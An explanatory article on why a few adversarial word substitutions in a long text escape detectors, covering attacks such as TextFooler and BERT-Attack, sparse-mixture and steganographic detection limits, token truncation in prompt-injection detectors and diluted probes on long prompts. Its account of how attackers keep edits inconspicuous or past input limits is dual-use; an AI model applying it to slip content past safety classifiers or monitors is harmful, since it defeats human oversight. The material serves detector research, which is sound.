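# Why a few changed words in a long document are hard for adversarial-text detectors to flag

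## Adversarial edits to text and the classifiers trained to flag them

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, spam and legitimate email, or credible and non-credible news. Most are now neural networks trained on thousands of labelled examples. Large online platforms use them to moderate posts, which gives someone whose posts keep getting blocked a reason to look for wording that passes. A very small change is often enough. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes a news article of more than 400 words about the Syrian city of Aleppo. Changing "east" to "south" in one sentence reversed a classifier's label for the whole article.

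One defence is a second classifier, the discriminator, which checks incoming texts for signs of tampering. Developers train it on a mix of ordinary texts and texts altered by an attacker (usually the researchers themselves). Discriminators do well in many published tests. The usual account is that they struggle when the document is long and the changes are few, but the evidence for this is mixed.

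### The target classifier and the adversarial example

Researchers call the classifier under attack the target, or victim, and write it as a function f that takes a text x and returns a label f(x). *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an adversarial example as a text x′, made from x by small changes, that means roughly the same as x but gets a different label, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x). *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) also requires a similarity score between x and x′ to stay at or above a chosen threshold, as a measure of whether the meaning is preserved. This score approximates human judgement, sometimes poorly.

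An example from Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion illustrates both conditions. Their target, a propaganda classifier, gave a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" a 94.76% probability of being propaganda. An attack program tried 26 rewordings and replaced "Despite" with "Given", which raised the classifier's probability of "no propaganda" to 54.65%. The edit preserves the sentence's tone and would not change most readers' opinion of it.

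The edit rate is the share of a document's tokens that the attacker changed. A token is the unit a language model reads, either a word or a piece of one. Many papers count whole words instead, which makes little difference here. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) points out that when an attacker may change at most Z tokens in a text of T tokens, a successful attack has an edit rate between 1/T and Z/T, so a fixed allowance of edits becomes a smaller share as the text grows.

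### Kinds of edit

Some attacks change individual characters. DeepWordBug picks out words that are important to the target classifier's decision and adds, drops, swaps or replaces letters in them, so that a familiar word becomes one outside the classifier's vocabulary. VIPER replaces letters with others that look like them. A reader may take DeepWordBug's edits for typing errors and miss VIPER's altogether. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which a team that relied on look-alike characters came last on the automatic score but ranked high when people judged whether the edits had preserved the content.

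Other attacks swap whole words for synonyms. TextFooler ranks the words of a text by how much the target's output changes when each one is removed, then works down the ranking, replacing words with close neighbours of the same part of speech until the label changes. PWWS is similar, but it takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. It orders replacements by both the importance of a word and the change in the target's probabilities, according to *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

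BAE and BERT-Attack get candidate words from a language model rather than a synonym list. The model fills a gap in the sentence with words that fit the surrounding text, and the attack keeps a candidate that pushes the target classifier towards an error. BAE can also insert new words. The results tend to be more fluent than with a synonym list, but a word that fits the gap may not mean the same as the original. For example, "good" and "bad" fit most of the same gaps.

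A discriminator has to handle substitutions that vary widely in quality. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) gives examples from short news items in which "Congress" becomes "Senate" and "final" becomes "ultimate", and few readers would notice either change. By contrast, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, quote a customer review about importing goods from the US and China in which TextFooler replaced "China" with "porcelain".

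### Why attackers change so little

The first reason is that edits can change a text's meaning, and an attacker who wants to spread a false story gains nothing from a version that no longer tells it. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that fooled its targets almost every time, but human judges rated only 7% of a sample of its outputs as preserving the original meaning. They found a changed meaning in 63% and nonsense in the other 30%. The sample consisted of short fact-checking items, where altering a single year or name can turn a true claim into a false one.

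A few edits are less likely to change the overall message of a long document than of a short one. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion examined the 20 highest-scoring attacks on news articles and judged that 19 had kept the message. In 13 of those, the edits damaged a sentence or two, but the rest of the article still conveyed the point. These were the best examples against a weak target, so the proportion overstates how often attacks preserve the message. Still, long articles are generally redundant enough that a reader can pass over one odd sentence, which helps the attacker.

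Many attackers also need to avoid making human readers suspicious. Tonni, Faustini and Dras, in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, give the examples of phishing emails, which must get past a spam filter and then look plausible to the recipient, and fake reviews, which fail if customers dismiss them as machine-made. People are moderately good at noticing adversarial edits. In a large survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, as summarised by Tonni and colleagues, readers judged 60.33% of adversarial texts to be computer-altered, against 21.43% of the originals, and found 45.28% of the changed words. Each additional edit therefore gives readers another chance to notice the attack. Some attackers don't need to avoid suspicion, such as someone trying to get an insult past an abuse filter, who only needs the insult to remain readable. An attacker who knows that a discriminator is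 in place must also evade it.

An attack program also has to search for its edits, usually by submitting many variants of a text to the target and observing the answers. Each submission is a query. Queries can cost money, and Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *LBA* that a flood of near-identical texts may expose the attacker. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) allowed each attack 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social media sites allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. Under that limit, BERT-Attack fooled a target on about 35% of single sentences but on none of 400 news articles. It spends its first queries testing the words of the text one by one, and a news article has far more than 50 words. The simpler version of their own method, which starts from rephrasings by a large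 language model, succeeded on 30% of the articles.

However, a tight query budget can lead to more edits. Guo and colleagues' attack substitutes words at random until the label flips, then tries to restore original words. Each restoration takes a query to check that the text still fools the target, so an attacker who runs out of queries early may be left with more changes than necessary.

### How many words successful attacks change

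Jin and colleagues' figures for TextFooler are old but cover an unusually wide range of text lengths. Each attack targeted BERT, a widely used language model, after further training for the task. The last column multiplies the average length by the average edit rate, so it is only a rough count of the words changed.

| Texts | Average length (words) | Words changed (%) | Approximate number changed |
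|---|---|---|---|
| Movie-review sentences | 20 | 16.7 | 3 |
| AG News items | 43 | 22.0 | 9 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 13.9 | 21 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 6.1 | 13 |
| Fake-news articles | 885 | 11.7 | 104 |

The edit rate does not fall steadily with length. It is lowest for the IMDB reviews and nearly twice as high for articles four times as long. Some classification tasks are harder to attack than others, and a long text may need many changes if it contains many separate clues that the target classifier can use.

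The most useful source on long documents is BODEGA, a benchmark that Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion built to test misinformation classifiers. It covers four tasks, and according to a later paper by Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, the texts average 24.4 words for single sentences that may contain propaganda, 41.3 for factual claims with their evidence, 320.4 for Twitter threads and 708.6 for news articles. With no limit on queries, BERT-Attack succeeded on 90% of the news articles and 72% of the single sentences. It changed about 3% of the characters in the articles and 9% in the sentences, but needed 910 queries per article compared with 76 per sentence. DeepWordBug changed less than 1% of an article's characters on average but succeeded on only a third of the articles. Twitter threads were harder to attack than either articles or single sentences, so length alone does not make a text easy to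 attack.

Fazla and colleagues ran their attack on the same tasks plus a fifth, on COVID-19 misinformation, and collected 6,503 successful examples. In news articles, the attack replaced 4.8% of the words on average. The rate was generally higher in shorter texts, although it was also low in the short fact-checking items. The number of words changed per news article is less clear. Fazla and colleagues give the length of the news texts as 1,972 words, which would mean about 95 changes, while the average of 708.6 words would mean about 34. The low rate may also be partly due to a limit on input length. One of the BODEGA targets accepts at most 512 tokens, so edits beyond that point in a long article cannot affect its output.

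Averages obscure single-word attacks, which matter most here. Of the successful examples, 2,130 were single-word substitutions that left the grammatical structure the same length. Fazla and colleagues report that these made up 90.48% of all single-word substitutions, which implies roughly 2,350 in total, or 36% of all successes. The count pools all five tasks, so the share among news articles alone is unknown, but one-word attacks are clearly not rare. *One Word is Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for search engines. Changing one word in a document altered its ranking in about half of the attempts, while the text stayed more than 97% similar to the original.

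Most detection experiments use shorter texts than BODEGA's news articles. AG News, IMDB and Yelp are the standard collections, and Zhu and colleagues give their median lengths as 44, 161 and 152. So a "long" text in this literature is often a review of a few paragraphs.

### The discriminator and how to score it

Like the target classifier, a discriminator D takes a text and returns a label, in this case 1 for adversarial and 0 for clean. When the target classifies film reviews as positive or negative, that sentiment is noise for D, because both clean and altered reviews can be either.

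To train a detector, researchers run attacks against a target model, keep the attempts that succeeded and mix them with clean texts. For *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) prepared 5,000 texts, half clean and half adversarial, for each combination of dataset, attack and target. Researchers can also use existing collections of attacked texts, such as the TCAB dataset. Some detectors don't need altered texts for training because they look for unusual words or measure how the target model's output changes when a word is removed. Document-level detectors give one result for the whole text, while token-level detectors score each token for signs of alteration.

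Suppose a document-level discriminator checks 1,000 texts, of which an attacker has altered 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered texts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean texts | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of altered texts that the discriminator flags, here 80/100 or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean texts that it flags, here 90/900 or 10%. Its plain accuracy is 89%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 texts are clean. Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance by averaging the success rates on the two groups. The discriminator gets 80% of the altered texts and 90% of the clean ones right, so its balanced accuracy is 85%, compared with 50% for the program that never flags anything.

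All these numbers depend on a threshold. A discriminator normally gives each text a score, and whoever runs it decides how high a score must be for the text to be flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more altered texts but also flags more clean ones. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance over every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen altered text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Zhu and colleagues report both the AUC and the true positive rate at a threshold where 10% of clean texts are flagged.

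### Five changed tokens in two reviews

Suppose an attacker replaces five tokens in a 1,000-token restaurant review with near-synonyms, and the target classifier changes its label from negative to positive. A 100-token review contains the same five replacements, each in the same immediate surroundings. The edit rate is 0.5% in the long review and 5% in the short one, so each altered token is accompanied by 199 unaltered tokens in the long review and 19 in the short one.

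An attacker would have to be careful or lucky to succeed with only five edits in 1,000 tokens. The average rate that Fazla and colleagues found for news articles would mean 48. But over a third of their successful attacks changed only one word, so five edits is well within what attacks achieve.

The five replacements are scattered through the review. An attacker can instead leave the original wording alone and add a block of new text, as Le and colleagues did in 2020 by attaching adversarial text to a post as a comment. Detection experiments use both methods. If the added passage is 100 tokens long, a detector that examines the document in pieces can encounter a piece made up entirely of added text. When five altered words are scattered across 1,000 tokens, a 100-token piece contains half an altered word on average.

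## How much evidence a few edits leave in a long text

Five odd words are easy to overlook in a long review, partly because it contains more odd words of its own. A simple statistical model shows how large this effect is. Suppose a detector gives every token a suspicion score, such as a measure of how unexpected the word is in its context. The scale is arbitrary, so let the scores of unaltered tokens have mean 0 and variance 1. An edited token's score has the same variance but a higher mean, m. The document has n tokens, of which the attacker edited k, and the detector has no information about which ones. For now, assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed.

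In the running example, k is 5. Setting m = 3 favors the detector, because a typical edited token then scores higher than 99.87% of unaltered tokens. Even so, a clean 1,000-token review contains on average 1.35 tokens that score above 3, compared with 0.135 in a clean 100-token review.

A few edits are harder to detect in a longer text because the detector has to search all n positions for them. If the edited positions were known, length would not matter. The average of the scores at five known positions has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, so a mean of 3 is 6.7 standard deviations above the clean value.

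### Averaging the scores

The simplest way to combine n scores is to average them. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n clean scores has mean 0, variance n and standard deviation √n. Each edit raises the expected sum by m without changing the variance. So k edits shift it by km, or km/√n standard deviations. Dividing by n to get the average does not change this ratio.

A standard normal variable Z exceeds 1.645 with probability 5%, so a detector allowed to flag 5% of clean texts can set its threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the clean mean. If the edits raise the average by d standard deviations, the detector flags the altered text with probability P(Z > 1.645 − d).

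For the 100-token review, d = 5 × 3/√100 = 1.5, and P(Z > 0.145) is 44%. For the 1,000-token review, d = 15/31.6 = 0.474, and P(Z > 1.171) is 12%. A detector that flagged texts at random would catch 5%.

### Taking the largest score

A detector can instead use only the score of the most suspicious token. This avoids diluting the edits, but the threshold has to rise with length because the highest clean score tends to be higher in a longer text. The chance that a clean score exceeds t is roughly e^(−t²/2), leaving out a less important factor. Among n clean tokens, about n·e^(−t²/2) therefore exceed t, and this number drops below one when t passes √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. This threshold is 3.03 for 100 tokens and 3.72 for 1,000.

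The false positive rate is exactly 5% when all n clean scores stay below the threshold t with probability 0.95. Each clean score stays below t with probability Φ(t), so Φ(t)^n = 0.95. This gives t = 3.28 for 100 tokens and t = 3.88 for 1,000.

In the long review, an edited token stays below the threshold with probability Φ(3.88 − 3) = 0.812, and all five do with probability 0.812⁵ = 0.352. The 995 clean tokens all stay below it with probability 0.950. The detector misses the attack only if both happen, which has probability 0.352 × 0.950 = 0.335, so it catches the attack 66.5% of the time. In the short review, an edited token stays below the threshold with probability Φ(0.283) = 0.612, and all five do with probability 0.612⁵ = 0.086. The clean tokens all stay below it with probability 0.952, so the detector misses the attack with probability 0.086 × 0.952 = 0.081 and catches it 92% of the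 time.

| Five edits, m = 3, 5% false positives | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the average (standard deviations) | 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Caught by averaging | 44% | 12% | 7% |
| Threshold for the largest score | 3.28 | 3.88 | 4.41 |
| Caught by the largest score | 92% | 66.5% | 37% |

Both detectors get worse as the text grows, but the one that averages scores loses nearly all its power by 1,000 tokens. Single-word attacks are even harder to detect. With one edit at m = 3 in 1,000 tokens, the detector that uses the largest score catches 23% of attacks, and the one that averages catches 6%.

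### Edits that grow with the document

These figures assume a fixed number of edits. If the attacker instead edits 5% of the tokens whatever the length, the long review contains 50 edits. The average then shifts by 150/31.6 = 4.7 standard deviations, and averaging catches 99.9% of the attacks. Extra length makes averaging less effective only if the number of edits grows more slowly than √n.

Jin and colleagues' figures for TextFooler show that real attacks can change either fewer or more words than the square root of the text length. The approximate number of changed words divided by that square root is 0.7 for movie-review sentences, 0.9 for IMDB reviews, 1.7 for Yelp reviews and 3.5 for fake-news articles. If the edits were equally conspicuous in all of these, averaging would work best on the fake-news articles, which are by far the longest. A detector that does better on long texts than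 on short ones therefore does not contradict the model, because the attack may have changed more words in the long texts.

### The sparse-mixture boundary

Averaging the scores and taking the largest are only two of many possible methods, so edits that both miss may still be detectable. Statisticians have worked out what the best possible method can do in a closely related problem, detecting sparse mixtures. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) gives the example of searching a radio spectrum for covert signals, which may slightly raise the power at a few unknown frequencies.

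In their model, each of n independent scores comes from the shifted normal distribution with a small probability ε and from the clean one otherwise. The number of edits is therefore random, with an average of nε, but the randomness makes little difference here. They write the edited fraction as ε = n^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1, and the shift as m = √(2r log n), with r between 0 and 1. Edits become rarer as β increases and more conspicuous as r increases. At r = 1, a typical edited score is about as high as the largest clean score.

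In this range, where β is above 1/2, averaging fails completely as n grows. The n^(1−β) edits shift the average by n^(1/2−β)·m standard deviations, which shrinks towards zero. Donoho and Jin prove the same for Fisher's method, a standard way to combine many tests by adding the logarithms of their p-values.

Whether any method can succeed depends on a detection boundary, ρ*(β):

- ρ*(β) = β − 1/2, when 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4
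- ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², when 3/4 < β < 1

The likelihood ratio test compares the probability of the observed scores under the two hypotheses, and no test does better when β and r are known. If r is above the boundary, this test separates altered from clean texts with error rates that fall to zero as n grows. If r is below it, every test becomes no better than guessing as n grows. Yuri Ingster found this boundary, and Jin later obtained it independently, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021).

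The reason for the two ranges becomes clear if a detector counts the tokens that score above some threshold √(2q log n) and checks whether there are too many. About n^(1−q) clean tokens exceed the threshold, give or take n^((1−q)/2). If the threshold is above m, an edited token exceeds it with probability of about n^(−(√q−√r)²), so the edits add n^(1−β−(√q−√r)²) to the count. (All these expressions leave out factors that grow only as powers of log n.) The edits stand out if this addition outgrows the random variation, which happens when

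(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)² > 0.

The left side is largest at q = 4r, which puts the best threshold at 2m, twice the typical score of an edited token. Few edited tokens score that high, but a far smaller fraction of clean tokens do, which makes the edits easier to detect. Substituting q = 4r gives r > β − 1/2, the first formula. When r exceeds 1/4, 2m is beyond the largest score that clean text is likely to produce, and raising the threshold that far gains nothing. The best choice is then q = 1, which gives the second formula.

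At q = 1 the detector is in effect checking the largest score, which is why that check works as well as any method in very long texts when edits are very rare (β of 3/4 or more). When edits are more frequent, checking only the largest score can miss attacks that a lower threshold would catch. Donoho and Jin's method, Higher Criticism, tries many thresholds and uses the one with the most striking excess of high scores, so it reaches the detection boundary without needing the values of β or r.

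### What the boundary means for one document

The long review has an edited fraction of 0.005, so β = log 200/log 1,000 = 0.77. A shift of m = 3 gives r = 9/(2 log 1,000) = 0.65. The boundary at this β is r = (1 − √0.233)² = 0.27, so the five edits are well on the detectable side. They would reach the boundary if m fell to 1.92.

Yet the largest-score detector misses a third of these attacks, and at m = 1.92 it would catch only 16%. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes detection as n grows while β and r stay fixed. At a million tokens, the same β and r give 25 edits, each with a shift of 4.24, and the detector would catch 98% of such attacks. But an attacker has no reason to keep β and r fixed in longer documents, and a detector has to judge the one document it receives.

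*Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* also expresses the boundary as the rarest edits that remain detectable at a given strength. For r = 0.65 the limit is β = 0.96, which would be 1.3 edits in 1,000 tokens. Two edits therefore count as detectable, but the largest-score detector catches them only 37% of the time.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. Donoho and Jin calculate how many standard deviations the count of high scores rises when β = 1/2 and r = 0.05. The boundary at that β is zero, so such signals are detectable with enough scores. With a million scores, the expected rise is 1.64, but Higher Criticism needs roughly 2.29. With ten billion, the expected rise is 2.29, but the requirement rises to 2.50. Donoho and Jin leave open whether their theory describes small samples well, and by their standards even a long news article is a very small sample.

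### A constant number of edits in ever longer texts

If k stays the same while n grows, β = 1 − log k/log n rises towards 1, and so does the boundary. Once β is above 3/4, the shift at the boundary is √(2 log n) − √(2 log k). The first term is roughly the highest score among n clean tokens, and the second is roughly how far the highest of k edited scores exceeds m by chance. Adding clean text increases only the first term, so the edits must become more conspicuous to be detectable as the text grows, however the scores are combined.

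The boundary shift increases slowly with length, though. For five edits it is 1.9 at 1,000 tokens, 2.5 at 10,000 and 3.5 at a million. Five edits with m = 3 would drop below the boundary at about 98,000 tokens, the length of a novel. A detector with a fixed limit on false positives starts to fail at much shorter lengths. To catch half of the five-edit attacks at 5% false positives, the largest-score detector needs m = 2.1 at 100 tokens, 2.7 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 10,000. Averaging needs 3.3, 10.4 and 32.9 at the same lengths, because its requirement grows in proportion to √n.

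### The square-root law of steganography

Researchers have studied a similar problem since the 2000s in steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking object, the cover, usually by making small changes to a digital photograph. A warden inspects the result and tries to tell whether it contains a message. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) states the main result as a square-root law, under which the amount of information a sender can hide securely grows in proportion to the square root of the available space.

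*Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) gives a short proof that, for a cover of n independent bits, a warden eventually succeeds if the number of bits the sender replaces, k, grows faster than √n. Suppose a clean bit is 1 with probability a and a replacement is 1 with probability b. A warden who counts the ones in a clean cover expects na of them, with a standard deviation of √(na(1 − a)). The replacements shift the expected count by k(b − a). Dividing this shift by the standard deviation gives km/√n, where m = (b − a)/√(a(1 − a)), which is the same expression as for averaged suspicion scores.

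The proof also covers every other detector the warden might use. It compares clean and altered covers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. When the changes are sparse, this divergence is close to half the square of the shift, (km/√n)²/2. If k grows more slowly than √n, the divergence falls to zero and the performance of every detector approaches that of guessing.

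Under this law, five changes in 100 elements are about as detectable as 16 in 1,000 or 50 in 10,000. The safe number of changes rises while the safe rate falls from 5% to 1.6% to 0.5%.

Neighbouring pixels depend on each other, as do neighbouring words. Filler, Ker and Fridrich proved the law for covers in which each element depends on the one before it, in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009). Filler also showed that, when there are few changes, the best test in this setting has a shift of k√(I/n), where I measures how much evidence the changes leave. This is again the averaging formula, with √I in place of m.

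Experiments with photographs agree well with the theory. In one set of results that Filler reproduces, the largest message that could be hidden at a fixed detector error rate grew as n^0.53, where n is the number of usable elements in the image. Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, repeated such tests with newer methods on two collections of about 10,000 images each and found that the law still held. As Vlasov expected, a message of fixed size became harder to detect in larger images, while one proportional to the image size became easier to detect.

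Strictly, the law applies to the number of changes. The choice of which elements to change can also carry information, so *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) gives the limit as about √n changes but √n·log n bits. An attacker on a text classifier has no message to send, so the relevant quantity is the number of changes.

### Why five edits can be detectable when √n is larger than five

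The square-root law gives only a growth rate, and its constant depends on how much evidence each change leaves, so five edits aren't necessarily safe just because five is below the square root of 1,000 (about 32). The law also assumes that no single change is enough to prove the cover was altered. Filler's proof for dependent covers requires every sequence of values to have some chance of occurring in a clean cover. If a change could produce a value that never occurs in clean covers, the warden would need to find only one such value.

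In the sparse-mixture model, far fewer than √n edits can be detectable because their scores can be ones that rarely occur in clean text. Real attacks on text produce edits that range from very unusual to ordinary. A scrambled spelling from DeepWordBug may be almost unknown in clean news articles, whereas "ultimate" in place of "final" is an ordinary word in an ordinary position. The square-root law is probably the better guide for ordinary substitutions like this one.

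A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a provider adds to a language model's output, and later editing removes it from some tokens. In *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) study when the few marked tokens that survive can be detected. In the simplest case, where each token carries a fixed amount of evidence and the effective vocabulary does not grow, more than about √n marked tokens must survive in a text of n tokens. Fewer are enough when the vocabulary offers more and more rare words, because a rare word can carry stronger evidence. The researchers also show that identifying which tokens are marked is harder than detecting that some are.

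The square-root law has exceptions. A sender who can reproduce the clean distribution exactly leaves no evidence, so the length of the message they can safely hide grows in proportion to n. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking results like the square-root law "with a pinch of salt" because other reasonable models of steganography also allow linear growth. An attacker whose substitutions were statistically identical to ordinary writing would be safe at any edit rate, but this is very hard to achieve because the edits must also fool the target classifier.

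A sender can also make the safe message size grow faster than the square root by choosing where to hide the message. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes senders who test images with their own detector and put most of the message in those that change the detector's output least. In earlier work cited there, the safe message size grew roughly as n^0.85 for batches of n images, up to 16,000. The proposed explanation was that some images produce almost no response however much the sender hides in them. The advantage shrank when the warden used a different detector from the sender's.

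### Where text departs from the model

The largest-score detector is most vulnerable to the assumption that clean scores follow a normal distribution. Real text contains surnames, technical terms, typing errors and jokes, any of which may score very high. Suppose the clean scores instead follow an exponential distribution, shifted to have mean 0 and variance 1. Very high scores are then much more common. The threshold for 5% false positives at 1,000 tokens rises from 3.88 to 8.88, and the detector catches only 5.5% of the attacks with five edits and m = 3, barely above the false-positive rate. At 100 tokens it catches about 10%. Averaging becomes the better method, still catching roughly 12% at 1,000 tokens and 44% at 100, because the average of many scores is close to normal even when the individual scores are not. Donoho and Jin obtain the same boundary curve for a type of exponential noise,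 but the signal there has to grow like log n instead of √(log n).

Averaging is more vulnerable to dependence between scores. For example, a review full of technical vocabulary may have slightly raised scores throughout. If such differences between documents have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score of a clean 1,000-token review has a standard deviation of 0.105 instead of 0.032. Averaging then catches 42% of attacks with 50 edits, down from 99.9%. Longer texts do not help much, because the differences between documents do not shrink as tokens are added. Subtracting each document's own average would not help either, because that would also remove the edits' contribution.

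The proof for Markov covers suggests that dependence between nearby words is a less serious problem. It may even help detection, because a misplaced word can make the following words less predictable too, so one edit raises several scores.

Scores also vary systematically with position. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, Kashtan and Kipnis (2024) look for a few human-edited sentences in articles written by a language model. They score each sentence by its average surprise per token. Longer sentences tend to score lower because words late in a sentence are easier to predict, and the opening sentences of paragraphs seem to score higher. Their test was ineffective on sentences of about ten tokens or fewer. They correct for sentence length and recommend setting the threshold with complete unedited documents, which preserves any dependence between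 sentences.

Edits also differ in how conspicuous they are. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reviews extensions of the theory in which the altered scores have a different variance from the clean ones, which changes the detection boundary considerably. Suppose the clean scores are again normally distributed and the five edited scores still have mean 3, but with a standard deviation of 2. A test on the largest score then detects 87% of attacks in the long review, up from 66.5%, because one clumsy substitution is enough to expose the attack.

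A careful attacker will therefore avoid the most conspicuous substitutions and try to reduce m. At m = 2, the largest-score detector catches 18% of the five-edit attacks in the long review. An attacker can also evade detection by making more edits that are each less conspicuous. Ten edits with m = 1.5 shift the average exactly as much as five with m = 3, but the largest-score detector catches only 13% of these ten-edit attacks. The attacker can also choose which words to edit, for instance where the surrounding text is already unusual.

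However, the attacker mainly wants to change the target classifier's answer, which limits the substitutions they can use. The least conspicuous substitutions may not affect the classifier, and the most influential words may have no good synonyms. If flipping the label of a longer text takes proportionally more edits, the evidence grows with length instead of weakening.

The attacker has to choose edits that affect the target, which also makes their positions less random than the model assumes. Ker notes that the square-root law no longer holds if the sender selects positions from too small a set of possibilities. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 tokens have much influence on the target's answer, all five edits are among them, and the detector can work out which 100 they are. It can then ignore the other 900 and, using the largest score, catch 92% of the attacks, as in the short review.

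## What a whole-document classifier learns from long texts

Most document-level discriminators start as a general language model such as BERT, which developers fine-tune (train further) on clean and altered documents, with one label per document. BERT is a transformer, a neural network that computes a vector for each token from the token itself and the text around it. The discriminator condenses these vectors into one and uses it to calculate the probability that the document is adversarial. In a long review, five edits can have little effect on that single vector, and training may lead the discriminator to rely on features other than the edits.

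### Tokens and the input limit

A tokeniser first splits the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary, which for BERT has about 30,000 words and word pieces. Common words usually stay whole, but a misspelled word tends to break into several short pieces. This makes character edits easier to recognise than synonym swaps.

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, including a marker at each end, and many programs cut off everything past that limit. The discriminator would then receive only the first 510 tokens of the 1,000-token review. If the five edits are in random positions, it would get two or three of them on average and none of them 3% of the time. It would miss a single edit 49% of the time. In a 4,000-token article, all five edits would lie past the limit about half the time.

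Such limits are still common. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) lists 14 published detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in text that a language model will read. Ten accept up to 512 tokens, and the other four accept up to 1,024 or 2,048. Four of the 14 come with instructions to split longer inputs into segments, and the other ten discard the excess.

Truncation does more harm when the target classifier processes more of the document than the discriminator does. If both have the same limit, every edit that helps the attacker is in the text that the discriminator processes.

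Detection also depends on whether the evidence is in one place or spread through the text. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested a detector that compares each new text with 100 labelled examples. One part of the detector reads only the first 256 tokens. It still recognised harmful content in prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, with AUCs of 0.811 and 0.758 in two versions of the test, because the harmful topic ran through the whole prompt. Another task was to check whether an answer agreed with a source passage. The answer came after the passage, so truncation removed it from every long input. But even on short inputs, this part of the detector was close to guessing. A few swapped words are local evidence, like the faulty answer, and a discriminator that reads all of them may still fail to use them.

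### Averaging a thousand vectors

After the last transformer layer, each token i has a vector h_i of several hundred numbers. The simplest way to condense them is mean pooling, which averages all n vectors:

h = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)/n

This dilutes the edits just as averaging the suspicion scores did. Five changed vectors are about 3.2 times (√10) harder to distinguish from ordinary variation in the 1,000-token review than in the 100-token one.

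Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, calculate the lowest error rate a linear classifier can achieve with such an average. Each of the L tokens in their model is a vector of random noise. In an altered document, R of the tokens also contain a fixed signal vector of length θ. The result depends only on θR/√L, which is the quantity km/√n from the previous section under other names. If half of the documents are altered, the lowest error rate is Φ(−θR/(2√L)). With five edits and θ = 3, this is 23% for 100 tokens and 41% for 1,000 tokens, where guessing gives 50%. These figures assume that the signal's direction is already known, so a classifier that has to learn it from examples will do worse.

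Researchers met the same problem in other fields. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017) describes a neural network that reads entire program files. Many informative features occur only once in a file, and averaging diluted them, so the designers kept the largest response instead. In *Why and when should you pool?* (2020), researchers added unrelated words from Wikipedia to labelled texts and compared several ways of condensing them. A method that combines attention with taking maximum values had a larger advantage over the others when the useful text was hidden among the added words, and also when there was less training data.

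How much averaging weakens a signal depends on how much of the text carries it. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports tests on detecting false statements in long answers written by language models. Taking maximum values gave an AUC of 0.783 and averaging gave 0.759 in one setting, while both gave 0.739 in the other. A long answer may contain errors in many places, and averaging would then lose little of the signal.

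At the other extreme, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, here those of Google's Gemini. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.69% of these requests in short prompts and 99.13% in very long prompts filled with computer code. A whole request is much more conspicuous than five synonyms, but in the long prompts it made up a far smaller fraction of the input.

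### What attention can recover

BERT has an alternative to averaging. As *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) explains, its designers introduced a class token, an extra learned vector that goes through the network along with the text. The classifier uses only the output at that token's position. The class token collects information from the other tokens through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens themselves.

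In the simple version that Barnfield and colleagues study, each token's weight is proportional to e^(βs), where s measures how well the token matches a learned query vector and β controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose β = 1 and s is the suspicion score from the previous section, which averages 3 for edited tokens. On average, an edited token then gets about 20 times the weight of an unaltered one. The five edits receive roughly 9% of the total weight in the long review, compared with 0.5% under plain averaging, and 51% in the short review. Attention therefore makes the edits much more visible, but their share of the weight still falls as the text gets longer.

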